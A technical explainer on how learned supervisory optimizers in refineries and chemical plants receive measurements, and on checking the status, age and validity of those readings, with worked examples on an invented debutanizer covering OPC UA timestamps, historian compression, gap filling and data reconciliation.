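# Quality of measurements and soft sensors feeding learned supervisory optimizers

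## What a supervisory optimizer is and how it sees the plant

A supervisory optimizer is software that chooses the setpoints of a plant's basic control loops to meet an economic or quality aim. A setpoint is the value a loop must hold, such as a flow of 40 cubic metres an hour or a temperature of 95 °C. Refineries and chemical plants have run such software for decades, using models that engineers wrote from physics or fitted to plant tests. A *learned* supervisory optimizer gets its model, or its whole decision rule, from training on plant records or in a simulator. Some learned optimizers now send new setpoints to working distillation columns and gas-treating units every few minutes.

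An optimizer gets all its information about the plant from instrument readings, estimates computed by other software, and laboratory results that are hours old. Together these form the optimizer's belief, meaning what it takes the plant's state to be (the hazard analysis method STPA calls this the process model). If the belief is wrong, the optimizer can calculate a setpoint that suits the believed state but not the actual one, and the control loops below will still apply it.

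### From instrument to setpoint

A distillation column is a good example of how the layers work. It separates liquids by boiling point. Feed enters part-way up a tower of perforated trays, and a steam-heated reboiler at the bottom boils some of the liquid. A condenser at the top turns the rising vapour back into liquid, and a pump returns part of that liquid to the top tray as reflux. Increasing the reflux, with more steam to match, sharpens the separation but raises the energy cost.

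A flow transmitter on the reflux line converts a physical effect, often the pressure difference across a plate with a hole in it, into a number. The plant's basic control system, called the distributed control system (DCS), reads that number about once a second, compares it with the setpoint and moves the reflux valve. It nearly always uses PID control, which bases the correction on the present error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing. Each loop handles one measurement and usually one valve, and it doesn't take prices or product specifications into account.

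The loops of a column disturb one another. For example, extra reflux cools the trays, so the steam loop has to replace the heat. Model predictive control (MPC) handles these interactions by using a process model to plan several moves ahead for many loops at once, within limits. As Control Engineering's *Advanced process control and real-time optimization* describes, the controller optimizes over a fixed stretch of future time, applies only the first step of the plan, measures the resulting state, and optimizes again. Plant staff often call this layer advanced process control (APC). Not every plant has one. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, dates its general use in refining and petrochemicals to the end of the 1980s and finds that other process industries adopted it much more slowly than people expected.

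The supervisory optimizer sits above MPC. Its classical form is real-time optimization, which the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) describes as optimizing setpoints online with large, rigorous steady-state models of the plant. These models hold only once the plant has settled, so the calculation usually runs at intervals of hours or longer. Learned optimizers are quicker. Tan (2026), in *AI optimisation in closed-loop control*, describes a product of his employer, the vendor Imubit, that issues new setpoints every few minutes and uses one to two hours of continuous plant history as context for each prediction.

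| Layer | Reads | Writes | Typical interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | A physical effect | A reading | A second or less |
| DCS loop | One reading and its setpoint | A valve position | About a second |
| MPC | Many readings and estimates, targets, limits | Setpoints for several loops | About a minute |
| Supervisory optimizer | Readings, estimates, laboratory results, prices, limits | Targets for MPC, or loop setpoints | Minutes if learned, hours if classical |

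The last cell of the "writes" column covers two designs. *The Secret Ingredient to Process Optimization* (Hydrocarbon Engineering, 2025), a vendor's article, notes that a learned optimizer can write setpoints directly to the DCS or send external targets to an existing APC system. In the second design, the APC system applies its own model and limits, which may reduce the effect of a bad target. When the optimizer writes directly to the DCS, the only protection between a bad setpoint and the valve is whatever range and rate limits the engineers configured there.

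Safety interlocks are separate from the optimizer, which should have no means of changing them. They shut equipment down when a pressure or level crosses a hard limit, but they do not prevent a tank from slowly filling with off-specification product.

The optimizer depends even more on its readings because the most profitable operating point usually lies on a limit. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, calls a limit *active* when the best steady operation keeps a variable exactly at it. He argues that getting the most throughput requires controlling the plant's bottleneck tightly, with the least possible back-off, which is the margin between the target and the limit. He also argues that this doesn't require a plant-wide model. In one of his case studies, simple PID controllers and logic that selects between their outputs handle seven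 constraints around a gas-liquid separator. So a plant can run at its limits without a learned optimizer. With or without one, it needs an estimate of its distance from those limits, and the back-off has to cover the error in that estimate.

### Two learned designs

In one design, training produces a model of the plant and an ordinary numerical optimizer searches it. Write *z* for the readings and estimates that arrive in a given cycle and *u* for the setpoints. The software then solves a problem of this form:

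choose *u* to maximize profit(*z*, *u*), subject to predicted impurity(*z*, *u*) ≤ limit − back-off

with one such line for every limit. Evonik Oxeno, a German producer of C4 chemicals, has something close to this. Its models combine machine learning with equations for thermodynamics and reaction rates, and they draw on more than a million simulations computed in advance. With them the software finds low-energy operating conditions that keep the product within specification, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*. Evonik's operators still review each recommendation before they act on it, and automatic transfer to the control system is under development.

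The other design uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decision rule by trial and error against a score. Training produces a *policy*, a function π that turns the readings directly into setpoints, *u* = π(*z*). *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) defines the best policy as the mapping from state to control inputs that minimizes the expected sum of costs over time while respecting the constraints. Since nobody wants trial and error on a live column, the trials generally take place in a simulator, which may itself be a learned model. For example, the refining magazine PTQ (2025) reports that engineers at the refiner Big West trained a neural network on the plant's history and then trained the controller through hundreds of thousands of simulated runs inside that network.

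Both designs take in the same *z*, so a wrong *z* misleads both, but an engineer can notice the error more easily with a searched model. It produces a prediction every cycle, which can be compared with the instrument readings ten minutes later. Its limits are also explicit, so widening a back-off changes the next move. A bare policy provides no prediction to check and no explicit limit to adjust. Its response to a stuck transmitter depends on what training included, and if no simulated transmitter ever stuck, that response is hard to predict without testing. Bloor and colleagues also note that the usual framework for constrained reinforcement learning satisfies constraints on average, which they consider insufficient for most engineering systems.

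Their mathematics also starts from a policy that receives the plant's *state*. A real plant supplies only readings, from which someone has to infer the state. The survey treats this problem, called partial observability, as a specialized branch of the field.

Practitioners have developed several compromises. Bloor and colleagues describe one in which a reinforcement-learning agent sets the economic schedule for an MPC layer, which then enforces the constraints. Another is to restrict the agent's choices. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) analyses a real deployment in which the policy picks one of three actions for each energy converter: off, or on at one of two predefined temperature setpoints. The restriction makes operation more stable but gives up some of the possible savings.

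Some plants already run learned supervisory optimizers, but industrial use is still patchy. Big West's optimizer runs a debutanizer, a column that separates butane from gasoline, and has raised throughput by 2%, according to PTQ. Aramco has several reinforcement-learning agents on the acid gas removal unit of its Fadhili gas plant, connected to the existing DCS with the interlocks intact. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports preliminary savings of 10–15% in amine and steam. All of these figures come from the companies themselves. Yokogawa, which supplied the Fadhili agents, has since made AI functions standard in its CENTUM control system, and its *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) gives 19 November 2026 as the start of sales. Yokogawa's algorithm also operates two valves on a butadiene column at ENEOS Materials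 in Japan, according to Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?*. That article also quotes Evonik's digital chief on the more cautious approach his company and Siemens are taking, in which new functions first observe and advise, and only later close the loop, within defined safety boundaries.

### Three kinds of feedback

Instrument readings are the fastest. Sturdy sensors in or on the pipe measure temperature, pressure, flow and level about once a second. An optimizer usually uses values a minute apart, or short averages, because a column takes many minutes to respond and second-by-second noise isn't useful.

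Composition is much harder to measure. No cheap probe can measure the percentage of pentanes in a stream of butane. The usual method is gas chromatography, in which an instrument vaporizes a small sample and sends it through a long, narrow tube from which the components emerge one after another. The analysis takes minutes at best, and the sample also takes time to reach the analyser. The analyser needs calibration and regular maintenance. Plants therefore buy few analysers and put them where they are most useful overall, which may not be where one would most help a particular controller.

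Data from a real debutanizer column have become a standard test for estimation software, which must estimate the butane left in the column's bottom product. *Approximated Orthogonal Projection Unit* (2024) explains that this stream has no analyser. The chromatograph is on the overhead product of the next column downstream, so the butane has to pass through more equipment before it is measured. *Small Moving Window Calibration Models for Soft Sensing Processes with Limited History* (2017) reports that the sensors deliver values every 6 minutes, while the butane measurement takes 45 minutes. To align the two, the study shifted the butane values by eight samples, or 48 minutes. A controller that waited for that measurement would always be responding to conditions in the column 45 minutes earlier.

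A soft sensor, which engineers also call an inferential, is a model that estimates a quantity from other measurements. The idea is much older than machine learning. Skogestad includes simple estimators of this type among the control elements that the process industry was already using in the 1960s. Soft sensors work on distillation columns because a mixture's boiling temperature at a given pressure depends on its composition, so a tray temperature can be used to estimate composition. For the benchmark debutanizer, *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) lists seven inputs: the top temperature and pressure, the reflux and distillate flows, the temperature of one tray, and two temperatures at the bottom.

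The estimate can update as often as its inputs do, typically every minute. Each update reflects new temperature and flow readings, but it contains no new information about composition beyond what the model can infer from them. On an operator's screen or in the optimizer's list of inputs, the estimate may look exactly like a measurement.

Laboratory results are the slowest measurements and usually the most trusted. A technician draws a sample, carries it to the laboratory, runs the analysis and enters the result. The interval between samples is often a shift or a day. It is easy to confuse with the delay between drawing a sample and reporting its result, which is often several hours. An online chromatograph is an instrument, but its interval and delay can be long enough that an optimizer has to treat it more like a quick laboratory.

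### The example column

This example uses an invented debutanizer, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. The column separates butane at the top from gasoline at the bottom. Some pentanes, the next heavier components, leave with the butane, and the specification limits them to 1.0 mol% of the top product. A learned supervisory optimizer writes setpoints for the feed, reflux and reboiler steam, and its objective favors higher throughput.

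| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Optimizer interval | 5 minutes |
| Pentanes in butane | Limit 1.0 mol%, optimizer's target 0.8 mol% |
| Soft sensor for pentanes | New estimate each minute, from a tray temperature, the reflux-to-feed ratio and the feed rate |
| Laboratory analysis of pentanes | One sample every 12 hours, result 4 hours later |
| Pressure drop across the column | Direct reading from a transmitter; flooding at about 30 kPa, optimizer's limit 27 kPa |

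In normal operation, vapour rises through a column's trays while liquid runs down past it. The column floods when there is too much of either. The vapour holds the liquid up, the trays fill, the pressure drop rises and the column stops separating.

The danger is realistic. PTQ reports that Big West's undersized debutanizer ran almost constantly near or beyond its flood point, and that before the optimizer was installed, operators ran it further from flooding when they could, which sacrificed some throughput.

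The two limits in the example conflict. More reflux, with steam to match, lowers the pentanes but raises the pressure drop. More feed also raises the pressure drop. The most profitable operating point is therefore at both of the optimizer's limits, 0.8 mol% and 27 kPa. If the optimizer could safely aim for 0.9 mol%, it could use slightly less reflux for each cubic metre of feed and fit more feed under the same 27 kPa. The plant therefore loses throughput every day to the 0.2 mol% of back-off, and how small that back-off can be depends on how good the pentane estimate is.

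The only direct check on that estimate is a laboratory result, which arrives twice a day. Each result describes the column as it was 4 hours earlier, when the technician drew the sample, and the optimizer has written setpoints 48 times since then. Just before the next result arrives, the latest sample is 16 hours old and the optimizer has written setpoints 192 times since it was drawn.

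## Checking that a reading is current and marked valid

The optimizer on the example column receives the pressure drop as a number, such as 22.0 kPa. On its way from the transmitter, the number passes through an input card, the DCS and usually a gateway, which translates between networks. It may also pass through a historian, the database where a plant keeps its past readings. The time of the measurement and a status of good, uncertain or bad should travel with the number, but either can be lost on the way even if the number arrives intact.

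### From the transmitter to the control system

Many transmitters send their reading as an electric current, with 4 mA for the bottom of the measuring range and 20 mA for the top. If the example transmitter covers 0–40 kPa, a pressure drop of 22 kPa becomes 4 + 16 × 22/40 = 12.8 mA. The scale starts at 4 mA so that a broken wire, which carries no current, looks different from a reading of zero. *Baumer Guideline for Analog Sensor Interfaces* (Fend, 2020) gives this as a reason process plants now rarely use the older 0–20 mA scale.

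Currents outside the normal scale can therefore signal faults. NAMUR, an international association of automation users in the process industries, standardized these currents in its recommendation NE 43. Beckhoff's *NAMUR basic information* gives the limits from the 2003 edition. The last column of this table converts them for the example transmitter.

| Current | Meaning under NE 43 | Converted to pressure drop |
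|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3.6 mA | Failure | −1.0 kPa or lower |
| 3.8 to 20.5 mA | Measurement | −0.5 to 41.25 kPa |
| 21.0 mA or more | Failure | 42.5 kPa or higher |

The gaps between the bands are safety margins, and a transmitter's output current should not fall within them. According to Fend, a transmitter can use the failure bands to report a broken sensor element, a failed self-test or a low supply voltage. NAMUR's *NE 43 has been revised* (2021) announces a newer edition, which adds a safety margin for signal detection in control systems and covers how devices behave during startup. Engineers should check that edition before configuring an input card.

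The bands help only if the card applies them. Suppose the example card has no low fault threshold and the transmitter fails at 3.6 mA. The card converts this to −1.0 kPa, and software that clips negative values reports 0 kPa, which makes the column appear to have plenty of room for more feed. Thresholds can also be too tight. Sensia's *Preventing False Trips in Legacy Trusted AADvance Systems* traces a false trip to a narrow operating window on the inputs. After the engineers changed the thresholds to match NE 43, the system accepted 3.79 mA as healthy and treated anything below 3.60 mA as a fault.

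A current can indicate a failure but not what kind. Digital transmitters can report more, and NAMUR's recommendation NE 107 sorts their diagnostics into four categories. NAMUR's *NE 107 has been revised* describes the 2017 edition. The meanings in the next table come from the OPC Foundation's *4.5.4 DeviceHealth Interface*. The last column gives each category's severity in OPC UA, the foundation's standard for exchanging plant data. These severities come from the foundation's *6.8.1 Process Value Qualifier and StatusCode Relationship for RIOforPA*, which covers remote input and output equipment in process plants.

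| NE 107 category | Meaning | Usual OPC UA severity |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The device or its peripherals malfunction | Bad |
| Check function | Someone is testing or configuring the device, or has entered a substitute value | Bad |
| Out of specification | The device is outside its specified range, or its diagnostics show a deviation | Uncertain |
| Maintenance required | The signal is valid, but the device is nearly worn out or will soon lose a function | Good |

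The manufacturer assigns each internal diagnostic to a category, and the user can change that assignment, as PROFIBUS explains for its PA fieldbus, a digital network for process instruments. Two identical transmitters can therefore report the same fault under different categories if a user has reconfigured one of them.

PROFIBUS PA devices send the status with every regular transmission of the value. Some fieldbus devices also check that values arrive on time. ManualsLib's *Parameter description*, from a valve positioner manual, describes a "stale counter" that sets how many consecutive late or bad values a receiving block accepts before it enters its fault state. Setting the counter to 0 turns the check off, so this setting is worth checking when tracing a feedback path.

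### What "good" includes

The DCS usually passes readings to other software through an OPC UA server. OPC Foundation's *7.38 StatusCode* requires every client (any program that reads from the server) to check a value's status before using it. Clients must not use bad values and should use uncertain ones "with care", so the engineer must set the rule for those.

A value can have good status even if no instrument measured it. OPC Foundation's *7.3 Data Access status codes* includes the code Good_LocalOverride, which typically means that someone has disconnected the input and typed in a number. The remote input and output mapping also gives good severity to one code for a device in simulation mode. A server that doesn't support status has to return good for everything, according to OPC Foundation's *7.11 DataValue*. An optimizer that checks only the severity will accept all of these values.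 To exclude overrides and simulated values, it has to read the full code as well.

Broken links are harder to handle because a DCS or gateway often holds the last good value when it loses contact with a source. This lets a control loop continue smoothly through a short interruption. The status should then show that the value is old, but the standards differ on how. The data access codes label it Uncertain_NoCommunicationLastUsable and keep the number. For older PROFIBUS devices, the remote input and output mapping converts "no communication" with a last usable value to a bad status, and the general OPC UA rule is to send no number with a bad status. The same broken cable could therefore give the optimizer either 22.0 kPa marked uncertain or a bad status with no number. Disconnecting the link during commissioning and recording what arrives is the practical way to find out which.

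Another code, Uncertain_LastUsableValue, means that whatever was updating the value has stopped doing so, for example because someone removed a connection from the configuration. Despite its name, the code does not indicate that the value is stale, meaning too old to describe the plant's present state, according to the OPC Foundation, which states that clients can detect staleness from the timestamps.

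### Source time and server time

An OPC UA value can carry two timestamps. The source timestamp comes from the device or program that produced the value, and servers that relay the value must not change it. It should show when the value or its status last changed. The server timestamp shows when the server received the value or when the value was last known to be accurate.

The OPC Foundation illustrates the difference with a device that checks its value every half second but sends an update only when the value changes. Even if the last update came three minutes ago, the server still renews its own timestamp every half second as long as the connection is good.

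The server timestamp is therefore a poor guide to a measurement's age, because a server can keep renewing it for a value that has stopped changing upstream. The source timestamp is better, but it makes a correct value look old if the value hasn't changed for a while. This rarely matters for the example pressure drop, which fluctuates slightly all the time. For steadier signals, the engineer can have the source send and timestamp a value at least once a minute, even if nothing has changed.

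When the status isn't good, the source timestamp can show when the source noticed the problem or when the server last tried to recover from it. A value that the gateway has held for 40 minutes could therefore have a source timestamp from a few seconds ago. The check should test the status first and use the source timestamp to calculate the value's age only if the status is good.

OPC UA also lets a client request a maximum age when it reads a value, but this doesn't replace the check. OPC Foundation's *5.11.2 Read* specifies that the age is calculated from the server timestamp, and that a server that can't meet the request returns its "best effort" value instead of an error. A client library's default can weaken the limit further. OPC Labs' *OPC Studio User's Guide and Reference* documents a library whose default maximum age is 2,147,483,647 milliseconds (almost 25 days), a setting that makes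 the client read from the cache.

### What the historian changes

Historians save space by storing only some of the values they receive. One method is a deadband, which ignores any change smaller than a set amount. With a deadband of 0.4 kPa, or 1% of the example transmitter's range, a pressure drop that rises by 0.05 kPa a minute produces no new stored value for eight minutes, so the record shows a flat line followed by a step. An optimizer that reads the filtered values gets data up to eight minutes old even when the transmitter is working properly, and a three-minute age limit would repeatedly reject it.

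Compression goes further by discarding points that lie close to a straight line between the points the historian keeps. When someone requests a value for a time between two kept points, the software usually interpolates along that line. This removes much of the normal noise, including the small fluctuations that help distinguish a working transmitter from a stuck one.

Interpolation also puts information from the future into a learned optimizer's training data. If the historian holds 22 kPa at 10:00 and 28 kPa at 10:20, it returns 25 kPa for 10:10, a value that depends on a measurement taken ten minutes later. A model trained on such data can appear to anticipate changes, but in live operation it has only the earlier value.

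OPC UA can label historical values as raw, calculated or interpolated. According to OPC Foundation's *5.3.3 Aggregate Information Bits*, a server asked for interpolated data should still mark a value as raw if a real one exists for that exact time. These labels are in the lower half of the status code, so an export that keeps only the good, uncertain or bad rating loses them. For training, engineers should export raw values with their full status codes and original timestamps. The export can't restore anything the historian discarded before storage, so engineers may need to turn off compression for the important signals several months before training.

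### How filled gaps become measurements

Status is often lost when data leave the control system. OPC Foundation's *5.4.2.18 DataValue* describes a way of writing values in JSON, a common text format, that leaves out the status when it is good. If a program accidentally drops the status field, all of its data will therefore look good. Cognite's *Reference*, which documents an industrial data platform, also treats a missing status as good. The platform leaves bad points out of its responses by default, so a user who doesn't change that setting sees unexplained gaps.

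Most models accept only numbers, so the data preparation software fills any gaps in the readings. The next table shows how two common methods fill in the pressure drop during a 15-minute outage.

| Time | Value and status at the server | Exported value | Filled with last value | Filled by interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 22.0, good | 22.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| 10:05 | None, bad | Empty | 22.0 | 23.5 |
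| 10:10 | None, bad | Empty | 22.0 | 25.0 |
| 10:15 | None, bad | Empty | 22.0 | 26.5 |
| 10:20 | 28.0, good | 28.0 | 28.0 | 28.0 |

The server correctly reported that it had no usable value at 10:05, 10:10 and 10:15, but the model receives five numbers that all look like measurements in either filled column. If operators raised the feed during the outage, the column filled with the last value appears to show that extra feed doesn't raise the pressure drop. Filling with zero can be just as misleading, because engineers often rescale inputs so that the average becomes zero, and a zero filled in after that step means "average pressure drop".

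The same thing happens in live operation. Imubit's optimizer reads one to two hours of history, so a 40-minute outage would replace one-third to two-thirds of the values for one input.

The remedy is to keep two extra columns for each important input: a flag that shows whether the value is a measurement or a substitute, and the age of the last real measurement. Software can then exclude periods with substitute values from training, or the model can use the extra columns as inputs.

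### The input register

Engineers can collect these checks in an input register, a table with one row for each value the optimizer uses. A register for the main inputs of the example column could look like this.

| Input | Source and interval | Permitted age | Status rule | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure drop | Transmitter through DCS and gateway, 1 minute | 3 minutes | Good, but no overrides or simulated values | None |
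| Tray temperature | Same path, 1 minute | 3 minutes | Same | None |
| Feed and reflux flows | Same path, 1 minute | 3 minutes | Same | Last good value, for one optimizer cycle |
| Pentane estimate | Soft sensor, 1 minute | 3 minutes, from its oldest input | Worst status among its inputs | None |
| Laboratory pentanes | Laboratory system, 12 hours | 18 hours, from drawing the sample | Released by the laboratory | None |

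Timestamps need special care in the last two rows. The software normally stamps a soft sensor's estimate with the time of the calculation. If the tray temperature froze an hour ago, the estimate still looks new, so its age has to be measured from its oldest input. A laboratory result should carry the time the technician drew the sample. If the system uses the time of entry instead, the result appears 4 hours newer than it is. The 18-hour limit covers the normal maximum of 16 hours and allows 2 hours for a late result.

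The permitted age has to be longer than the normal gap between updates, or the check will reject healthy readings, and short enough that the variable can't cross its safety margin unnoticed. The example column has 3 kPa between the optimizer's limit of 27 kPa and flooding at about 30 kPa. If the pressure drop can rise by at most 0.3 kPa a minute, it can cross that margin in 10 minutes. The optimizer may act on a reading just before it expires and then wait 5 minutes for its next cycle. That leaves at most 5 minutes for the permitted age, and less once the engineer allows for the time the column takes to respond. The register's limit of 3 minutes meets both requirements if the source sends a value every minute.

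In each cycle, the software then applies three conditions to an input:

1. The status is one that the register accepts.
2. The age, calculated as the current time minus the source timestamp, is between zero and the permitted age.
3. The value is within its allowed range.

A missing timestamp should count as a failure. Small differences between clocks can make an age slightly negative, so the software can allow a second or two. A larger negative age means that one of the clocks is wrong, which makes the age of every value timestamped by that clock unreliable.

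The result of the check can reach the optimizer as a gate or as model inputs. A *gate* runs outside the model and blocks any value that fails the check. It works with any model, but the engineer has to define what the optimizer does without that value, which a later section covers. With *inputs*, the status and age enter the model alongside the value, so the model can learn to rely less on older readings. This only works if training included enough old and missing readings. Otherwise, a large age has an unpredictable effect on the output. A gate is safer for values that protect a limit, such as the pressure drop, because engineers can test it separately from the model.

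### A reading held at 22 kPa

Suppose the gateway loses its connection to the DCS at 10:00, just after receiving a pressure drop of 22.0 kPa, and for the next 40 minutes it holds that value and leaves the status as good. The optimizer runs eight times in this period, and each time it calculates that the column is 5 kPa below its 27 kPa limit. It can then keep raising the feed until the column floods, as a later section describes.

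A range check of 0–40 kPa doesn't catch the failure, because 22.0 is an ordinary value. A rate-of-change limit doesn't catch it either, because the value isn't changing. The age check works if the gateway has kept the original source timestamp. At 10:05, the optimizer's first cycle after the failure, the reading is 5 minutes old and exceeds its permitted age of 3 minutes, and by 10:40 it is 40 minutes old.

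The age check fails, however, if the gateway puts a new source timestamp on the held value each time it sends it.

| At 10:40 | Gateway keeps the original time | Gateway stamps the current time |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 22.0 kPa | 22.0 kPa |
| Status | Good | Good |
| Source timestamp | 10:00 | 10:40 |
| Calculated age | 40 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Range check | Pass | Pass |
| Age check | **Fail** | **Pass** |

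A gateway can give an old reading a new timestamp without any obvious mistake in its configuration. OPC UA requires a server to preserve the source timestamp of a value it receives from another OPC UA server. But many older protocols, including the widely used Modbus, send a plain number with no time or status. The gateway then has to create the timestamp itself, and it may use the time at which it read the number from its own memory. The same problem can arise when data is converted for older software. OPC Foundation's *A.4.3.4 Timestamp* describes a proxy, a program that makes OPC UA data available to older OPC clients. If the source timestamp is missing, the proxy uses the server timestamp instead. The older client receives only one time, with nothing to indicate which kind it is.

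One defence is a heartbeat, a counter that the DCS increases every few seconds and sends to the optimizer along the same path as the readings. If the gateway loses its connection to the DCS and keeps the last values it received, the counter stops changing, even if the timestamps still look current. The optimizer should check that the counter has changed since its last cycle and, if it hasn't, treat every reading on that path as stale. Engineers can test this by disconnecting the DCS from the gateway and confirming that the check fails within the maximum age permitted for a reading.

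The heartbeat only covers the path from the DCS onwards. If the transmitter freezes at 12.8 mA, the DCS still receives a valid current, converts it to 22.0 kPa and marks it good with a new timestamp, while the counter runs normally. Detecting that fault requires evidence from the signal's own behaviour or from other instruments.

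## Finding readings that are wrong but marked good

Checks of status and age can miss four common kinds of fault. A *bias* is a constant offset, such as a reading that is always 3 kPa too low. *Drift* is an offset that grows, often over weeks, as a sensor ages or gets dirty. A *stuck* signal, such as one from a frozen transmitter, no longer follows the process, and a *noisy* signal varies more than the process does. A *gross error* is an error too large to be ordinary noise. This table lists the usual tests, from least to most effort.

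| Test | Bias | Drift | Sticking | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Only if the value leaves the range | Same, often very late | Missed at an ordinary value | Only extreme spikes |
| Rate of change | Only a sudden start | Missed | Missed | Catches spikes |
| Flatline | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught if the test also has an upper limit |
| Redundant instruments | Caught if larger than their normal disagreement | Same, once it has grown | Caught once the process moves | Caught |
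| Balance | Caught if large compared with the errors of all the meters | Same, once it has grown | Caught once the flows change | Mostly missed, because averaging removes it |
| Principal components | Caught if it breaks a normal relation between variables | Same, once it has grown | Caught once related variables move | Often caught |

### Tests on one signal

Oil companies use allocation software to divide shared production between fields. This software normally flags values that are missing, stuck or out of range, according to *Gross Error Detection* (2015), although some of the thresholds can seem arbitrary. Engineers can derive thresholds for a supervisory optimizer from how fast the process can change and how much margin it has.

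A range that depends on operating conditions is a tighter test than the transmitter's full 0–40 kPa range. If the pressure drop across the example column is never below 15 kPa at normal feed rates, software can reject any lower reading at those rates. This catches a failed transmitter that reads 0 kPa, but not one frozen at 22.0 kPa.

With the example column's rate limit of 0.3 kPa a minute, a jump of 5 kPa in one minute must be a measurement fault. If the software compares each reading only with the previous one, it flags the jump once and then accepts the wrong readings that follow. Comparing with the last accepted value works for longer, but the allowed change grows with time and reaches 5 kPa after 17 minutes. The alarm should therefore stay on until someone has checked the transmitter. A drift of 0.5 kPa a week is too slow for any useful rate limit to catch.

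A flatline test measures how much the signal has varied over a recent window and flags it if the variation is below a normal minimum. The window can't exceed 5 minutes, the same limit as for a reading's age, because operators need time to act before the column floods. Five minutes contains only five one-minute values but about 300 of the DCS's one-second readings, so it's better to run the test in the DCS, which also has the signal before a historian's deadband or compression flattens it. Even there, the test can miss a blocked sensing line if the transmitter's electronics add enough noise.

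### Comparing redundant instruments

A second pressure-drop transmitter allows a direct comparison. If each has a standard deviation of 0.3 kPa, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42 kPa. Readings of 22.0 and 25.0 kPa differ by about seven times that, so at least one transmitter is almost certainly wrong, though the comparison doesn't identify which. Since a high pressure drop is the danger, the optimizer can use the higher reading until someone finds the fault. This reduces throughput somewhat if the higher reading is the wrong one.

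With three transmitters, software can vote by taking the middle value. If they read 22.0, 24.9 and 25.1 kPa, the middle value is 24.9 kPa, while the average is 24.0 kPa. The middle value stays within the range of the two healthy transmitters, however wrong the third becomes. The software should still report the outlier, because a second failure could make the middle value wrong.

Voting assumes that the instruments fail independently. If a sensing line shared by three transmitters blocks, all three will give the same wrong value, and the vote will accept it. Separate connections to the column reduce this risk.

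An engineer could instead subtract the reading of a gauge at the top of the column from that of a gauge at the bottom. This uses existing instruments but may be too imprecise. If each gauge has a standard deviation of 2 kPa, the difference has a standard deviation of 2.8 kPa, nearly as large as the 3 kPa margin between the optimizer's limit and flooding.

### Balances and data reconciliation

A mass balance checks several flow meters against each other without duplicating any of them. In steady operation, the feed to the column equals the overhead product plus the bottoms. Suppose the meters show a feed of 100 t/h, an overhead flow of 32 t/h and a bottoms flow of 62 t/h, with standard deviations of 2, 1 and 2 t/h. The imbalance is

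*r* = 100 − 32 − 62 = 6 t/h.

If the meter errors are independent, their variances add, so the imbalance has a standard deviation of √(2² + 1² + 2²) = 3 t/h. The imbalance is therefore *z* = 6/3 = 2.0 standard deviations from zero.

Data reconciliation adjusts the measurements by the least weighted amount that makes them balance. Write *y* for a measured flow, *x* for its reconciled value and σ for its standard deviation. The calculation minimizes

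Σ ((*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*)/σᵢ)², subject to *x*(feed) − *x*(overhead) − *x*(bottoms) = 0.

To solve it, add λ times the balance to the sum and set the derivative for each flow to zero. This gives

*xᵢ* = *yᵢ* − ½λ*cᵢ*σᵢ²,

where *c* is +1 for the feed and −1 for each product. Substituting these values into the balance gives ½λ = *r*/Σσ² = 6/9. Each meter therefore takes a share of the imbalance in proportion to its variance, here 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9:

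- Feed: 100 − 6 × 4/9 = 97.3 t/h
- Overhead: 32 + 6 × 1/9 = 32.7 t/h
- Bottoms: 62 + 6 × 4/9 = 64.7 t/h

The 0.1 difference in the balance is due to rounding. *On-Line Optimization*, by Chen, Pike and Hertwig, gives the same solution in matrix form for many linear balances at once, *x* = *y* − *QAᵀ*(*AQAᵀ*)⁻¹*Ay*. Each row of *A* contains the coefficients of one balance, and *Q* is the matrix of measurement variances.

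The *global test* uses the minimized sum to check whether the adjustments are too large to be noise. Here the sum is *r*²/Σσ² = 36/9 = 4.0. If only random, normally distributed errors are present, the sum follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each independent balance. The 5% limit for one balance is 3.84, so the test flags a gross error. At the 1% level the limit is 6.63, and the same readings pass.

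The threshold matters because the test runs so often. Healthy meters produce an imbalance of at least 2.0 standard deviations about 4.6% of the time. At that threshold, the software would raise about 13 false alarms a day if it ran the test in each of the optimizer's 288 daily cycles and the noise were independent between cycles. Averaging over an hour reduces the noise and makes a lasting bias easier to find, but it doesn't reduce any calibration error that the standard deviations include.

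### What one balance can't identify

Three different single-meter faults explain the imbalance equally well.

| Flow, t/h | Reading | Reconciled | True, if feed reads 6 high | True, if overhead reads 6 low | True, if bottoms reads 6 low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 100 | 97.3 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| Overhead | 32 | 32.7 | 32 | 38 | 32 |
| Bottoms | 62 | 64.7 | 62 | 62 | 68 |

The sizes of the adjustments don't show which meter, if any, is wrong. Reconciliation changes the feed and bottoms readings by 1.33 times their meters' standard deviations and the overhead reading by 0.67, but only because it adjusts less precise meters more. Dividing each adjustment by its own standard deviation, rather than the meter's, gives 2.0 for all three. A leak or a rising liquid level could also cause the imbalance while every meter works properly.

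If one meter is wrong, reconciliation spreads its error over the others. Suppose the bottoms meter reads 6 t/h low. The feed reading of 100 t/h is correct, but reconciliation lowers it by 2.7 t/h. The example soft sensor uses the feed rate and the reflux-to-feed ratio, so if it took reconciled flows, the faulty bottoms meter would distort its pentane estimate, even though the soft sensor doesn't use that meter. Reconciliation assumes that measurements have no systematic errors, so a drifting meter biases the reconciled values (*Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation*, 2024).

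A single balance is also a weak check on the smaller flows. At a 5% significance level, a bias must reach about 9.7 t/h for the test to detect it 90% of the time. That is about 10% of the feed but 30% of the overhead flow.

More balances can identify the faulty meter. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the same flow passes through three meters, one before a heat exchanger, one between the exchanger and a reactor, and one after the reactor. This gives two independent balances. The meters read 730, 718 and 736 kg/h, each with a standard deviation of 12 kg/h, and the reconciled flow is 728 kg/h. A fault in the middle meter could make it read 658 kg/h instead.

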